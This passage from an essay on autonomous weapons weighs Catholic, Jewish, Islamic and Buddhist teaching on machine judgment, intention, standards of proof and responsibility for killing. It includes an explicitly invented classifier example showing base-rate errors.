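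Arkin's account of atrocities also has a gap. He lists reasons why armies kill civilians, including revenge, genocide, forced compliance and strategic usefulness, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. This is a good answer to the problem of an enraged platoon taking revenge, but it does not address a government that terrorises a town as a matter of policy, because the government does the thinking and the weapon only has to carry out its orders.

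Progress since Arkin wrote has nevertheless weakened the claim that machines must judge badly. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that telling a uniformed, armed combatant from a civilian is no harder than driving through a city, where a driverless car must interpret a police officer's signals and allow for drivers who break the rules. He left open whether driverless cars would make roads safer. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and by their operators' figures they injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. General-purpose AI models have improved even faster. They can work for hours on hard technical problems without help, and can often identify the detail in a moral dilemma that makes the usual rule unsuitable. Computers can now apply rules to cases their programmers did not foresee, contrary to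 what a critic might have said ten years ago.

Fighting differs from driving, however, because the enemy is trying to deceive you. Dombrovszki concedes that camouflage and mimicry are normal in war, but replies that everyone has an interest in keeping combatants and civilians distinct. Guerrillas who hide among civilians have no such interest. A model may also reason well about a surrender described in text but fail to recognise one through smoke on a thermal camera. Developers cannot yet guarantee that good conduct learned in training will carry over to the unfamiliar conditions that are common in battle.

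So the claim is probably true today of weapons that hunt for people in towns, and that is reason enough not to use them there. But it depends on the present state of engineering. A religious body that based a permanent ban on it would be assuming that engineers will never overcome this limitation, and they have recently proved many similar assumptions wrong.

### Whether machines judge at all

Arkin says that he does not use "autonomy" in the philosophical sense of free will and moral agency, and that because robots lack moral agency, a human being must always be responsible for their use. He therefore accepts the third of the six steps in Leo's argument. He rejects the combination of the first and the fifth, because he thinks a machine that reliably follows the rules may be trusted with the decision, whether or not it makes a moral judgment.

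Others defend the third step by pointing to how programmers build machines. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) argues that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. Those who reject the codifiability thesis can argue similarly that if no set of rules captures morality, a machine that runs on rules cannot judge morally. This argument works well against a weapon with a written list of permitted targets, but less well against systems that learn from examples, because nobody writes down the rules they follow. Aquinas himself says that a prudent person faces infinite particulars, and that experience reduces them to the limited number of things that usually happen, which is a fair description of training a neural network.

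But Aquinas thinks prudence takes more than skill with particulars. It must also serve a good end that the person actually wants, so a thief who plans a burglary brilliantly has only a counterfeit of it. A targeting system may be as skilful as the thief, but to have prudence it would also have to care about justice, or at least about something. Leo's list of conscience, responsibility and recognition of the other seems to describe what is missing.

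A sceptic will ask how anyone could tell that a machine lacks a conscience. We infer that other people have consciences from what they do and say, and some machines now say similar things. If a system responded to moral considerations across every kind of case, explained its decisions and corrected its mistakes, a functionalist (someone who thinks that a mind is defined by what it does) would say that it was judging. *Antiqua et Nova* rejects this view in a footnote but does not refute it. However, a model trained on human writing would talk about conscience whether or not it had one, so its talk is weak evidence.

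A machine may also be capable of some of the three items on Leo's list and not others. Recognising someone as a person seems the one that a machine might most plausibly acquire. Personal responsibility is more demanding, because it includes accepting blame, making amends and repenting. The philosophical dispute about consciousness is far from settled, and better performance on tests will not settle it. For now, the claim that machines do not judge is reasonable, but believers hold it with more confidence than the evidence alone supports.

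### Whose intention counts

The just war criterion of right intention forbids certain motives and requires a desire for peace. On the forbidden motives, Aquinas quotes Augustine, who thought the real evils of war were such things as love of violence, vengeful cruelty and the lust for power. Augustine also told Boniface, a Roman general, to be a peacemaker even while fighting. A machine has none of the forbidden motives, but it also lacks the required one because it cannot want peace.

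Buddhist teaching places even more weight on intention. In the *Anguttara Nikaya*, an early collection of discourses, the Buddha identifies karma with *cetana*, usually translated as intention or volition. An act shapes a person's future, including future lives, because of the intention behind it. Commentators in the Theravada tradition of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia therefore list five conditions for a full act of killing: there is a living being, the killer knows it is alive, the killer intends its death, the killer makes an effort to bring that about, and the being dies as a result. Someone who steps on an unseen insect has not killed in this sense.

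A weapon without *cetana* produces no karma of its own, but this does little to excuse its user. The person who launches it wants people to die and makes the effort, so they have the full intention to kill. Another early discourse describes a professional soldier who asks the Buddha whether warriors who die in battle go to a heaven. The Buddha twice declines to answer, then says that such a man's mind is already set on the deaths of others, and that he is reborn in a hell. A good cause does not obviously help him. In just war theory, the commander's intention can help to justify a killing, but in these texts it is what makes the killing so grave.

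Some texts from Mahayana, the other main branch of Buddhism, allow an exception. In one story, a ship's captain learns that a passenger plans to murder the five hundred others on board, and kills him out of compassion, partly to spare him the karma of the murders. The captain is willing to go to hell for it. His compassion for this particular man is essential to the story. An autonomous weapon cannot feel such compassion, and its operator cannot feel it for a person the weapon has not yet found.

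In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave the most developed secular version of the argument from intention. They hold that anyone who makes a life-and-death decision in war must act for the right reasons. Dombrovszki quotes their main example, a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. The sociopath takes no pleasure in harming people, but does not regard harm as a reason against doing anything. He obeys orders, attacks only combatants, never uses excessive force, and is effective because nothing troubles him. They argue that if it is wrong to send this man to fight, it is also wrong to send a machine, because a machine cannot act for moral reasons either.

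Dombrovszki objects that just war theory has traditionally applied right intention to the decision to go to war, which politicians make, not weapons. He is right about the usual textbook division, but Augustine's advice to Boniface was about how a general should fight. He also objects that the argument would condemn driverless cars too, since they may have to choose which of two people to hit. One can reply that a car's purpose is to carry passengers and its makers try to prevent fatal accidents, whereas the weapon is meant to kill. The reply is weaker if programmers decide in advance whom the car should hit.

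*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that Purves and his colleagues confuse what makes a person good with what makes an act good. Someone who pulls a child from a river only for the reward has still done the right thing. Aquinas would not separate the two so cleanly, since he thinks vanity spoils the act of giving alms. But his example involves a bad motive, and a machine has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) builds on this difference, arguing that, given how soldiers really behave, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The Iraq survey makes this argument more persuasive.

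Defenders of autonomous weapons answer more simply that the commander's intention is enough, as it is with an artillery shell. On this view, if the ruler wants a just peace and the commander orders a lawful attack, the right intention lies with them, as it always has. The comparison with a sociopath is misleading because he is a person with duties of his own. This answer follows naturally from treating the weapon as an instrument, and it succeeds when the commander knows roughly what will be hit, such as a column of tanks at a river crossing.

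Relying on the commander's intention works less well when a weapon spends six hours over a district looking for armed men. The commander intends to kill enemy fighters. If the weapon finds a farmer with a rifle on his back and kills him, nobody intended to kill a farmer. Killing by mistake is common in war, but a soldier who shoots the farmer has at least formed an intention about the man in front of him, and could have formed a different one. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders issue advance control directives, which would let them remain morally and legally responsible for what autonomous weapons do. It also lists knowledge of the circumstances among the usual requirements of moral responsibility. A directive can record a commander's purposes in advance, and good ones would rule out many mistakes, but it cannot include facts that arose after the commander wrote it.

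### Whether good results would cure the fault

Suppose machines improve until, in a certain kind of operation, they kill six civilians where soldiers would have killed ten. Arkin thinks there might then be a moral imperative to use them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also finds strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons, even leaving aside cost and arms races, and says any argument for a ban must outweigh those reasons.

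Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think there is always a strong reason against letting a machine decide who dies, but they accept that a large enough moral advantage over human soldiers could outweigh it. They apply the same reasoning to landmines. A mine that can choose its victims is open to an objection that an ordinary mine is not, because it makes a choice and does so without the right reasons. They admit that such a mine might still be the better weapon if it spared civilians.

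Leo concludes that lethal decisions may not be entrusted to machines at all, which rules out this kind of weighing. He can appeal to the Christian principle, dating back to Paul's letter to the Romans, that one may not do evil so that good may come. Similarly, most people would object to a software system that convicted defendants with no human judge, even if it made fewer errors than juries do. Aquinas's conditions explain why, since nobody in the process would have any inclination to justice.

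The four extra civilian deaths are the strongest argument against him. Those civilians never agreed to die so that a conscientious person could make the decision, and it would be hard to explain to their families why this mattered more than their lives. A believer can answer that ten deaths from an honest mistake and six from a process in which no one exercised judgment are different kinds of wrong, which can't be compared simply by counting. Pacifists and absolutists have always had to give a similar answer. But it is uncomfortable, and a religious teacher who gives it should admit that more people may die as a result.

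Further progress would steadily weaken the claim that machines judge badly. The claim that machines do not judge at all would hold however accurate machines became, though it would fail if a machine somehow acquired a conscience. The claim that good results would not cure the fault is the most durable of the three, because it already assumes good results. But it cannot support a ban by itself, because it depends on there being a fault in the first place. In Leo's argument, the fault is that nobody judged.

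Much of what Arkin wants does not require a machine to decide on a killing. *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020) suggests mixed teams in which machines monitor the ethical conduct of everyone on the battlefield, and *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes teams that combine a machine's precision with a person's awareness of the situation. A system that warned a frightened soldier that the figure ahead was a child, or locked the trigger until the soldier looked again, could prevent some of the killings that worry Arkin. Such a system is compatible with paragraph 198, because the soldier would still have to judge that the target may be killed. The remaining dispute is about weapons that fire when no person has made that judgment, and how many lives they would have to save before a believer should accept them.

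## Doubt and proof: how certain one must be before using force

Aquinas calls a judgment rash when it lacks solid evidence, and it is often unclear whether a distant figure is a fighter or a farmer. Software that sorts people into fighters and civilians expresses this doubt as a number. Jewish, Muslim and Catholic jurists set standards of proof long before anyone could calculate such a number. But most of their standards come from courts, and armies have always acted on weaker evidence than a court would accept.

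### What courts required

Maimonides, a twelfth-century rabbi and jurist, set one of the strictest standards. Negative commandment 290 in his *Book of Commandments* forbids judges to punish on a strong conjecture, even one that is almost certainly right. In his example, translated in Sefaria's *Sefer HaMitzvot, Negative Commandments 290*, a man chases his enemy into a house. People run in after them and find the enemy dying and the pursuer standing over him with a dripping knife. The court may not execute the pursuer, because no witness saw the killing. Maimonides reasons that likelihoods range widely, and that if the law allowed executions in a case this probable, judges would move on to weaker and weaker cases until they were executing people on a guess. At worst, he argues, refusing lets a guilty man go free, and in another translation he says it is better to free a thousand guilty people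 than to execute one innocent person.

The Mishnah, a rabbinic law code from about 200 CE, rules that if a murderer becomes mixed into a crowd and nobody can pick him out, the court may execute none of them. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin 9:3* takes this to mean that judges must be completely sure who the murderer is. Rabbi Judah would have locked up the whole crowd, but the rabbis of the Talmud found this so unfair to the innocent that they confined his ruling to a few special cases. Hadran's *Sanhedrin 79* describes a related ruling about a man who throws a stone into a group of nine Jews and one gentile and kills one of them. He would be liable to execution only if the victim was a Jew. The odds of that are nine to one, but because the people were fixed in place, the rabbis treat the odds as even and spare him.

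Jewish courts did rely on some probabilities, even in capital cases. A murderer was exempt from the death penalty if his victim was already dying of a hidden wound. In a Talmudic discussion translated on Sefaria, the rabbis point out that a court executes a murderer without ruling this out, because most people are healthy and the court assumes the victim was too. One traditional explanation is that a majority may settle a background fact once the court is certain who struck the blow. A score that rates a man as "probably a fighter" leaves uncertain the very point on which these courts wanted certainty.

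Islamic law has a similar story about a bloody knife, which Rabb recounts in *Doubt in Islamic Law*. A patrol found a man holding a knife over a corpse, and he confessed. The caliph Ali sentenced him to death. Then a second man admitted to the murder, and the first explained that he was a butcher who had just slaughtered a cow and had confessed because he thought nobody would believe him. Ali apparently let both men go. The story is probably apocryphal, but later jurists used it to illustrate the maxim that judges should avoid criminal punishments in cases of doubt. The maxim applied above all to the *hudud*, the fixed penalties for offences such as theft. Rabb explains that its word for doubt, *shubha*, covers far more than "reasonable doubt" does in American law, including ambiguity in the law itself and moral unease about the punishment. Later legal works attribute the maxim to Muhammad,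 but Rabb (2010) finds in *Islamic Legal Maxims as Substantive Canons of Construction* that early jurists cited it as an anonymous saying.

The Catholic standard is moral certainty, or confidence high enough to exclude reasonable doubt but short of proof. Pius XII (1942), in *Discorso di Sua Santità Pio XII al Tribunale della Sacra Romana Rota*, explained it to the judges of a church court that mostly hears marriage cases. He placed it between absolute certainty, which leaves no possibility of error, and probability, which leaves a well-founded fear of error. He thought it unreasonable to demand absolute certainty of a court, but considered probability insufficient for a verdict. Church courts still apply this standard and, according to the 2023 article *Moral certitude and the Australian Royal Commission*, may not convict on the balance of probabilities.

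Pius XII also discusses clues that prove little separately but leave no reasonable doubt together. He says a judge becomes certain in such a case by seeing that only the truth of the charge could sufficiently explain why all the clues occur together, not by adding up probabilities. By this standard, a score of 0.97 is not yet a reason to convict anyone, though the evidence behind it might be if a person could examine it and rule out the innocent explanations.

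### An invented classifier

Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 adults in a district are fighters, and that a classifier correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. It flags 1,800 fighters and 1,960 civilians, so only 48% of the people it flags are fighters. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any system that searches a large population for a small group.

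An officer who knows that a system clears 98% of civilians cannot conclude that a flagged man is 98% likely to be a fighter, because that likelihood also depends on how rare fighters are. If *p* is the proportion of fighters in the population, *d* the share of fighters the system detects and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are fighters is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, even a low *f* produces many false alarms.

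| Invented case | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 fighters in 100,000 adults, 2% of civilians wrongly flagged | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| Same district, one civilian in 1,000 wrongly flagged | 1,800 | 98 | 95% |
| Same district, two independent systems must both flag a person (each with the original error rates) | 1,620 | 39 | 98% |
| 50,000 fighters in 100,000 adults, 2% of civilians wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |

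Engineers would have to cut the false alarms from one civilian in 50 to about one in 1,000, without missing more fighters, for 95% of the flagged people to be fighters. Requiring a second system to agree may be easier, but it works this well only if the two systems make unrelated mistakes. Delivering bread to a barracks, for example, could give a baker both suspicious phone contacts and suspicious movements. Multiplying the probabilities would hide this error by treating the two clues as independent. Asking what else could explain them, as Pius XII advised, would catch it.

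The last row shows that the original classifier does very well in a place where half the adults are fighters. An army therefore cannot assume that a system's test results from the front will hold in a city.

A result of 48% fails every standard described above, and even the balance of probabilities, which church courts reject as too weak. The other results are harder to assess, because none of these jurists gives a percentage. Maimonides would presumably reject 98% as well, since he refuses to convict the man with the knife, who is at least that likely to be guilty.

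### Whether these rules reach into war

The main objection to using such standards to argue against weapons is that soldiers must often decide while in danger. A court holds the defendant in custody, and nobody is at risk while the judges deliberate, but a soldier who waits for two witnesses may be killed before they arrive. An army that followed Maimonides' rule would lose to any army that did not. Courts also punish guilt, which soldiers need not establish before they attack enemy combatants.

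Much of this is right. Maimonides and the Mishnah were addressing courts, so it would be a mistake to quote commandment 290 against a missile crew. The doubt maxim is meant for judges, and Pius XII was not thinking about soldiers. The ICRC's *Islamic law and the right to life in armed conflict* (2026) notes a similar division within Islamic law, whose due process rules often resemble human rights law while its battlefield rules are closer to the law of war.

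Vitoria's rules, however, are about war. He holds that soldiers must presume certain people innocent "until the contrary is shown", including women and children, farm workers and other peaceable civilians, foreign visitors, and clergy unless they fight. Hartigan, in *Innocent Becomes Noncombatant*, credits him with making innocence an objective matter of whether someone bears arms. Under that test, a classifier that detects rifles at least uses the right criterion, unlike one that flags phone contact with fighters. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on international conflicts contains a comparable presumption, requiring attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

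Vitoria also asks whether soldiers may kill enemy boys who will probably take up arms when they grow up. He concedes that someone might defend the practice, but rejects it because "it is intolerable that any one should be killed for a future fault", and adds that the boys can be held captive or exiled instead. His answer rules out killing people because they are predicted to become fighters, however accurate the prediction.

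Vitoria's work only partly supports the critics. In explaining why Deuteronomy orders the killing of every adult male in a captured city, he suggests that the law deems all such men guilty and that nobody can tell the guiltless from the rest. An army that counted every man of military age as a fighter could cite this passage in its defense. Medina (2013), in *The Innocent in the Just War Thinking of Vitoria and Suárez*, also objects that both theologians allow collective punishment of innocent people during and after a just war.

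A well-known Islamic story extends the concern about doubt to combat. During a raid, Muhammad's companion Usama caught up with an enemy, who declared that there is no god but God. Usama killed him anyway, judging that he had said it only from fear of the spear. Muhammad rebuked him, asking, in the translation on Hadith Unlocked, "Did you tear his heart" to find out whether he was sincere. In the version in QuranX's *Sahih Bukhari / Hadith 6872*, another Muslim chasing the same man heard the words and held back. Usama's guess was quite likely correct, but it did not justify killing a man who had given an outward sign that protected him. That sign was a profession of Islam, so the story does not establish a general protection for civilians. Verse 4:94 of the Qur'an comes closer to doing so. In Muhammad Asad's translation on al-quran.info, it tells believers going to war to "use your discernment"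 and not to dismiss someone who offers a greeting of peace. In his note, Asad reads this as a ban on treating noncombatants as enemies.

The objection is also weaker than it seems, because it depends on danger and haste. War allows weaker evidence than a court does mainly because waiting can be fatal. That reason fully applies to a soldier under fire, but it hardly applies to a drone strike planned days ahead on a listed man in his home. His attackers have time to investigate, and he is not fighting anyone while he sleeps. Systems that generate target lists from phone and location data, as Israel's reportedly do, produce many cases of this kind. The more an attack resembles carrying out a sentence on a known individual, the more reason there is to ask for the kind of evidence a court would want.

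### The pursuer and the burglar

Jewish law allows killing without a trial under the law of the pursuer, or *rodef*. Maimonides, in *Rotzeach uShmirat Nefesh*, his laws of murder and the protection of life, says that anyone who sees one person chasing another to kill him must stop the pursuer, by killing him if necessary. The rescuer needs no court or witnesses, but he must use the least force that will work. If he kills a pursuer he could have stopped by breaking the man's leg, he has shed blood and deserves death, although the court does not execute him.

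The burglar case helps defenders of automated targeting more. Maimonides allows a householder to kill someone who breaks in, on the presumption that the burglar would kill an owner who resisted. The owner knows nothing about this burglar's intentions and relies on a generalisation about burglars, roughly as a target profile relies on a generalisation about targets. Doubt counts against the burglar, since the owner has to spare him only if it is "as clear to you as the sun" that he means no harm.

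The permission has narrow limits. It ends when the burglar turns to leave or when other people surround him, and it never applies in a field or an animal pen, where a thief does not expect to meet the owner. In each exception the danger to life has passed or was never great. The owner can see the burglar inside the house, so he is certain of what the man has done and guesses only at what he will do next. An automatic gun that guards a base against people breaking in at night is fairly close to this case, while a drone that follows a flagged man to his own bedroom is far from it.

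Rabbis disagree about how far the law of the pursuer governs war. A study sheet that collects Maimonides' rulings lists three views about wars between secular nations. Some authorities permit such wars only as self-defence, with all the limits that apply to a rescuer. Others treat defensive war as a separate category with its own permissions, and a third group treats war in general as a separate licence to kill. Under the second and third views, an army need not show that each person it attacks is a pursuer, and some commentators permit operations in which non-combatants might die. In support of restraint, Ematai (2023), a Jewish organisation, cites the commandment to leave one side of a besieged city open so that civilians can escape, but it says several other sources on sparing lives in war express an ethos rather than clear law.

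The category of pursuer can also expand to cover more people. Brody, in *Does Jewish law prohibit killing noncombatant civilians during warfare?*, reports one view that a civilian who actively encourages or supports terrorism may count as a pursuer. Washofsky, in *War and terrorism in Jewish law*, warns of a similar expansion with torture, where he expects that a rule meant for suspects who certainly know where a bomb is would soon cover suspects who only might know. His worry resembles Maimonides' fear that accepting one level of likelihood would lead to accepting lower ones. Software makes this easier because it can give everyone in a district a score for "support".

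Berman (2020), in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, exempts static defensive systems such as anti-missile batteries from his criticism, because self-defence permits and may even require them. He is much more troubled by offensive weapons, and observes that in the Bible even justified killing involved risk to the killer. That risk bears on the standard of proof. The householder may act on a presumption because hesitating could get him killed, whereas waiting for a better look endangers only the drone. A commander can answer that a fighter who gets away may kill someone else, which is sometimes true, but the commander then needs evidence of that danger and can't rely on the householder's presumption.

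### Double effect and a known error rate

Catholic moralists judge the foreseen deaths of bystanders by the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions are met. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm.

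Hartigan credits Vitoria as the first to apply this reasoning to conduct in war. Vitoria allows an army to fire cannon at a fortress even when it knows innocent people are inside, because it could not otherwise fight the guilty. He forbids the bombardment if taking the fortress would make little difference to the war, and he permits even unintended killing of the innocent only when there is no other way to carry on a just war. He supports this with Jesus's parable of the farmer who leaves the weeds standing to avoid pulling up the wheat with them.

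The doctrine of double effect fits a classifier's mistakes badly. When a classifier misidentifies a civilian, the weapon aims at him in particular, unlike the families in Vitoria's fortress, who were only near the target. Whether his death is still a side effect depends on how one describes the commander's plan.

On one description, civilian deaths are neither the commander's aim nor his means. He wants to kill fighters, the deaths of civilians do not help him, and he would be glad if the system never flagged another farmer. Every army also knows that its soldiers will shoot some people by mistake, and every court knows that witnesses sometimes lie. If foreseeing a rate of error made each error intentional, nobody could justly fight a war or run a criminal court.

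But the commander cannot order the system to kill fighters, because it cannot pick them out. He can only order it to kill the people it flags. In the invented district, that means 3,760 people. He knows that only 48% of them are fighters, so he cannot honestly believe that any particular one is an enemy. Someone also chose the threshold at which the system flags a person. A stricter threshold would have spared many civilians but missed some fighters, so catching those fighters means killing more civilians.

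The second description is more convincing for the district in the example, though the deaths are not quite a "means", since the operation would go better without them. The fault comes earlier, when the commander deliberately attacks each person without adequate reason to think that person a combatant. This violates Vitoria's presumption of innocence and fails the condition that the act must not be wrong in itself. Where the evidence about each person is strong, the few remaining mistakes look much more like the ordinary tragic errors of war, but they would still have to meet Vitoria's demand that there be no other means. If an analyst could clear most of the flagged civilians by studying the video for five minutes, an army that skipped this step could not call their deaths unavoidable.

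### Whether people make more mistakes

Arkin's case for robots extends to errors of identification, since soldiers may make more of them than machines do. In *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare*, Sapir imagines an autonomous drone deciding whether to strike terrorist leaders, and asks whether its decision would be any worse than a human's or might "even be better". But he concludes that using such weapons broadly would be "a terrible moral mistake". Good figures for soldiers' errors are hard to find. If soldiers in the invented district would wrongly attack 3% of civilians, however, they would hit 2,940, which is 980 more than the classifier that seemed reckless.

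Maimonides' reasoning gives this reply some support. He feared that judges would follow their imagination and convict on weaker and weaker evidence. A written threshold does not drift in this way, but a commander can lower it for every weapon in the army within seconds after a bad week. A fixed threshold protects civilians from drift only if somebody outside the chain of command can see it and object when it changes.

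Making fewer mistakes than soldiers also does not show that a machine meets the standard. If soldiers really did attack 3% of the civilians in a district, their way of fighting would be wrong under Vitoria's presumption, and an army could not justify the classifier by comparing it with them. The comparison is a stronger argument for the machine where the soldiers' conduct is defensible and the machine makes fewer mistakes under the same conditions.

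A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. A patrol that meets 500 civilians and wrongly shoots one in fifty kills ten. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 1,000 has a twentieth of the patrol's error rate, but if it scans all 98,000 civilians in the district and a weapon attacks everyone it flags, 98 die.

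## Responsibility for killing through an agent or a device

A soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake can be questioned, but some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame when a machine picks the target. Religious jurists spent centuries on earlier cases of indirect harm, in which people killed or did damage through hired men, servants, children, animals and fire. Their rulings differ on who is responsible for such harm and what they are responsible for.

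### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of the argument is by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

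If the programmers warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A machine that learns can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders artillery to fire accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow agrees that this works for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that class. But the more a machine really chooses its targets, the less its orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to punish the officer.

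The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that we can blame only what we can punish, and that punishment requires someone who can suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would mean nothing to a grieving family unless the robot's suffering moved us as a person's does. If it did, the robot would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

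Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because killing people without accepting responsibility means treating them like vermin. Armies that used these weapons would have to either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish officers for things they could not control.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that this argument depends on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a good reply. A commander who gives a ten-year-old a rifle does not control whom the child shoots, and the child is too young to bear the blame. But the example also counts against Sparrow's conclusion. When a child soldier kills a villager, most of us blame the adult who handed over the rifle and don't think doing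 so is unfair.

### "No agent for a transgression"

Jewish law normally treats an agent's act as the act of the person who sent him, so a man can betroth a wife through an agent. The rule does not extend to wrongdoing, under the principle that "there is no agent for a transgression." If Reuben tells Simon to steal an ox, Simon is the thief. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* describes two reasons the Talmud gives for this exception. The first is that people should obey a master over a student when their orders conflict. God is the master here and Reuben the student, so Simon should have refused. The second is a close reading of a verse in Leviticus.

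In a passage translated on Sefaria, the Talmud applies the rule to a man who tells his agent to kill someone. The agent is liable and the sender is exempt. Shammai the Elder disagrees. He cites the prophet Nathan, who accused King David of killing his soldier Uriah "with the sword of the children of Ammon" after David arranged for Uriah to die in battle. The rabbis suggest that both sides consider the sender guilty before Heaven and differ only over how guilty he is.

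A sender can be liable when the agent cannot choose whether to act. The Talmud discusses who is liable if a courtyard, which can legally acquire ownerless things that land in it, "acquires" something stolen. Ravina says the sender escapes liability only if the agent has a duty to keep the commandment. Rav Sama says the sender escapes only if the agent could have declined. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable.

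Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, applies both tests to AI. Daniel Nevins is an American Conservative rabbi, and his movement's law committee approved this responsum by 18 votes to none. He finds that current machines have neither obligations nor free will. He writes that whipping a driverless car for murder would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. He therefore concludes that liability stays with the person who set the machine to work.

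Another text complicates this apparent solution to Sparrow's gap. According to a Mishnah quoted in Sefaria's *SBHC Summer Kollel*, a man who sends fire with a child or a mentally incompetent person is exempt in human courts and liable only before Heaven. Rabbi Michael Abraham explains that the sender is liable for causing the damage indirectly, not through agency, and that a court cannot compel payment for indirect damage. If machines are like the child in this case, their users may be guilty even though no court can act against them.

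The Talmud's discussion of the fire suggests a way to decide. One opinion exempts a man only if he gives the child a glowing coal, which the child must then fan. If he hands over a flame, he must pay, because the damage is certain. Rabbi Yohanan holds him liable only if he also supplies the wood and kindling. An army that arms a drone, gives it a target profile and sends it out to attack has likewise supplied everything needed to cause the harm.

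Other rulings on indirect harm, or *grama*, are more lenient. Nevins discusses work on driverless cars by two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka. They draw on a distinction that the medieval commentator Nachmanides made in discussing Sabbath labour. An ox under the yoke is like a tool in a craftsman's hand, while a laden donkey walks by itself. They also cite the case of someone who sets a dog on an enemy, which is forbidden, although in law the bite is the dog's own act. Sprung and Malka conclude that passengers should not have to pay for accidents they could not have anticipated. By the same reasoning, a guided missile resembles the ox, and a drone that searches for targets resembles the donkey.

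In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Murderer and the Preservation of Life*, Maimonides applies similar limits to murder. A man who hires a killer, sends his servants to kill or ties his victim in front of a lion has shed blood and deserves death from Heaven, but the court may not execute him under the ordinary law. Because this could encourage murderers, Maimonides lets the king execute such people, and the court too if the times require it. If neither does, the court must have them beaten almost to death and imprisoned for years, to deter others who might arrange a killing in the same way and expect to escape punishment.

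Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein raised the same concern about technology in a lecture near the end of his life, which Nevins quotes. He warned that a clever thief could commit a perfect robbery by indirect means, and he called on leading rabbis to close the loophole. Nevins insists that a human must remain responsible for matters of life and death. He looks for whoever is most responsible for the particular act and allows for shared liability, but does not settle whether the responsible person is the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user.

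Berman is less confident that a responsible person can be identified. He argues that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon that blame for what it does cannot clearly rest on any of them. He discusses David's murder of Uriah alongside an earlier story in which King Saul orders his guards to kill the priests of Nob and, when they refuse, has to find another man to do it. But the David story suggests that one person can still be blamed when others are involved. David acted through a general and an enemy army, and told the general that the sword devours one way or another, yet Nathan named David as the killer.

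### Direct and indirect causes in Islamic law

Muslim jurists distinguish the *mubashir*, who does harm directly, from the *mutasabbib*, who brings it about indirectly, for example by digging a well in a public road. The *Majalla*, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, gives the usual maxims for damage. A direct agent must pay even if he meant no harm, while an indirect one must pay only if he did something wrong, such as digging where he had no right to. If both are involved, the direct agent is liable.

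Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, which issues fatwas, illustrates the last maxim with a case in which one man ties up another and a third person kills the bound man. It asks how the maxim can apply when the direct killer is a driverless car, a machine that imitates human decision-making.

Jurists cannot simply treat the machine as the killer, because accountability before God (*taklif*) applies only to sane adults. A well-known hadith says that the pen recording people's deeds is lifted from the sleeper, the child and the insane. Muhammad and Rahmani, writing in a Pakistani journal, argue that autonomous weapons lack the legal capacity that Islamic law requires and are incompatible with command responsibility, which presupposes a human decision-maker. *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* classes AI systems as tools and extends liability to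 manufacturers, programmers and operators who meet the usual conditions. It finds no obstacle to giving AI a limited financial personality in future. That might allow damage to be paid for from a machine's assets, but it would not make the machine culpable.

Saputra and Daipon write in *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas* (2026) that classical criminal law has no precedent for non-human actors that simulate human thought and agency. Classical jurists did not consider such machines, but they did discuss a related problem, in which a man orders a small child or a madman to kill. Many in the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools made him liable to retaliation as if he had done the killing himself, because the child was like a weapon in his hand. Abu Hanifa, the founder of another school, reasoned similarly about someone who kills under threat of death.

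The precedent for animals is more lenient. *The Liability of Non-Human Acts (Al-‘Ajma’ Jubar)* examines a hadith that waives liability for harm done by an animal, and the conditions under which the owner must still pay. If a swarm of drones is treated like a stray camel, its commander may owe nothing unless he was careless, whereas treating it like a child with a knife makes him the killer. The child is the better comparison, since a camel that tramples someone is not doing what its owner sent it to do.

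### Cooperation in wrongdoing

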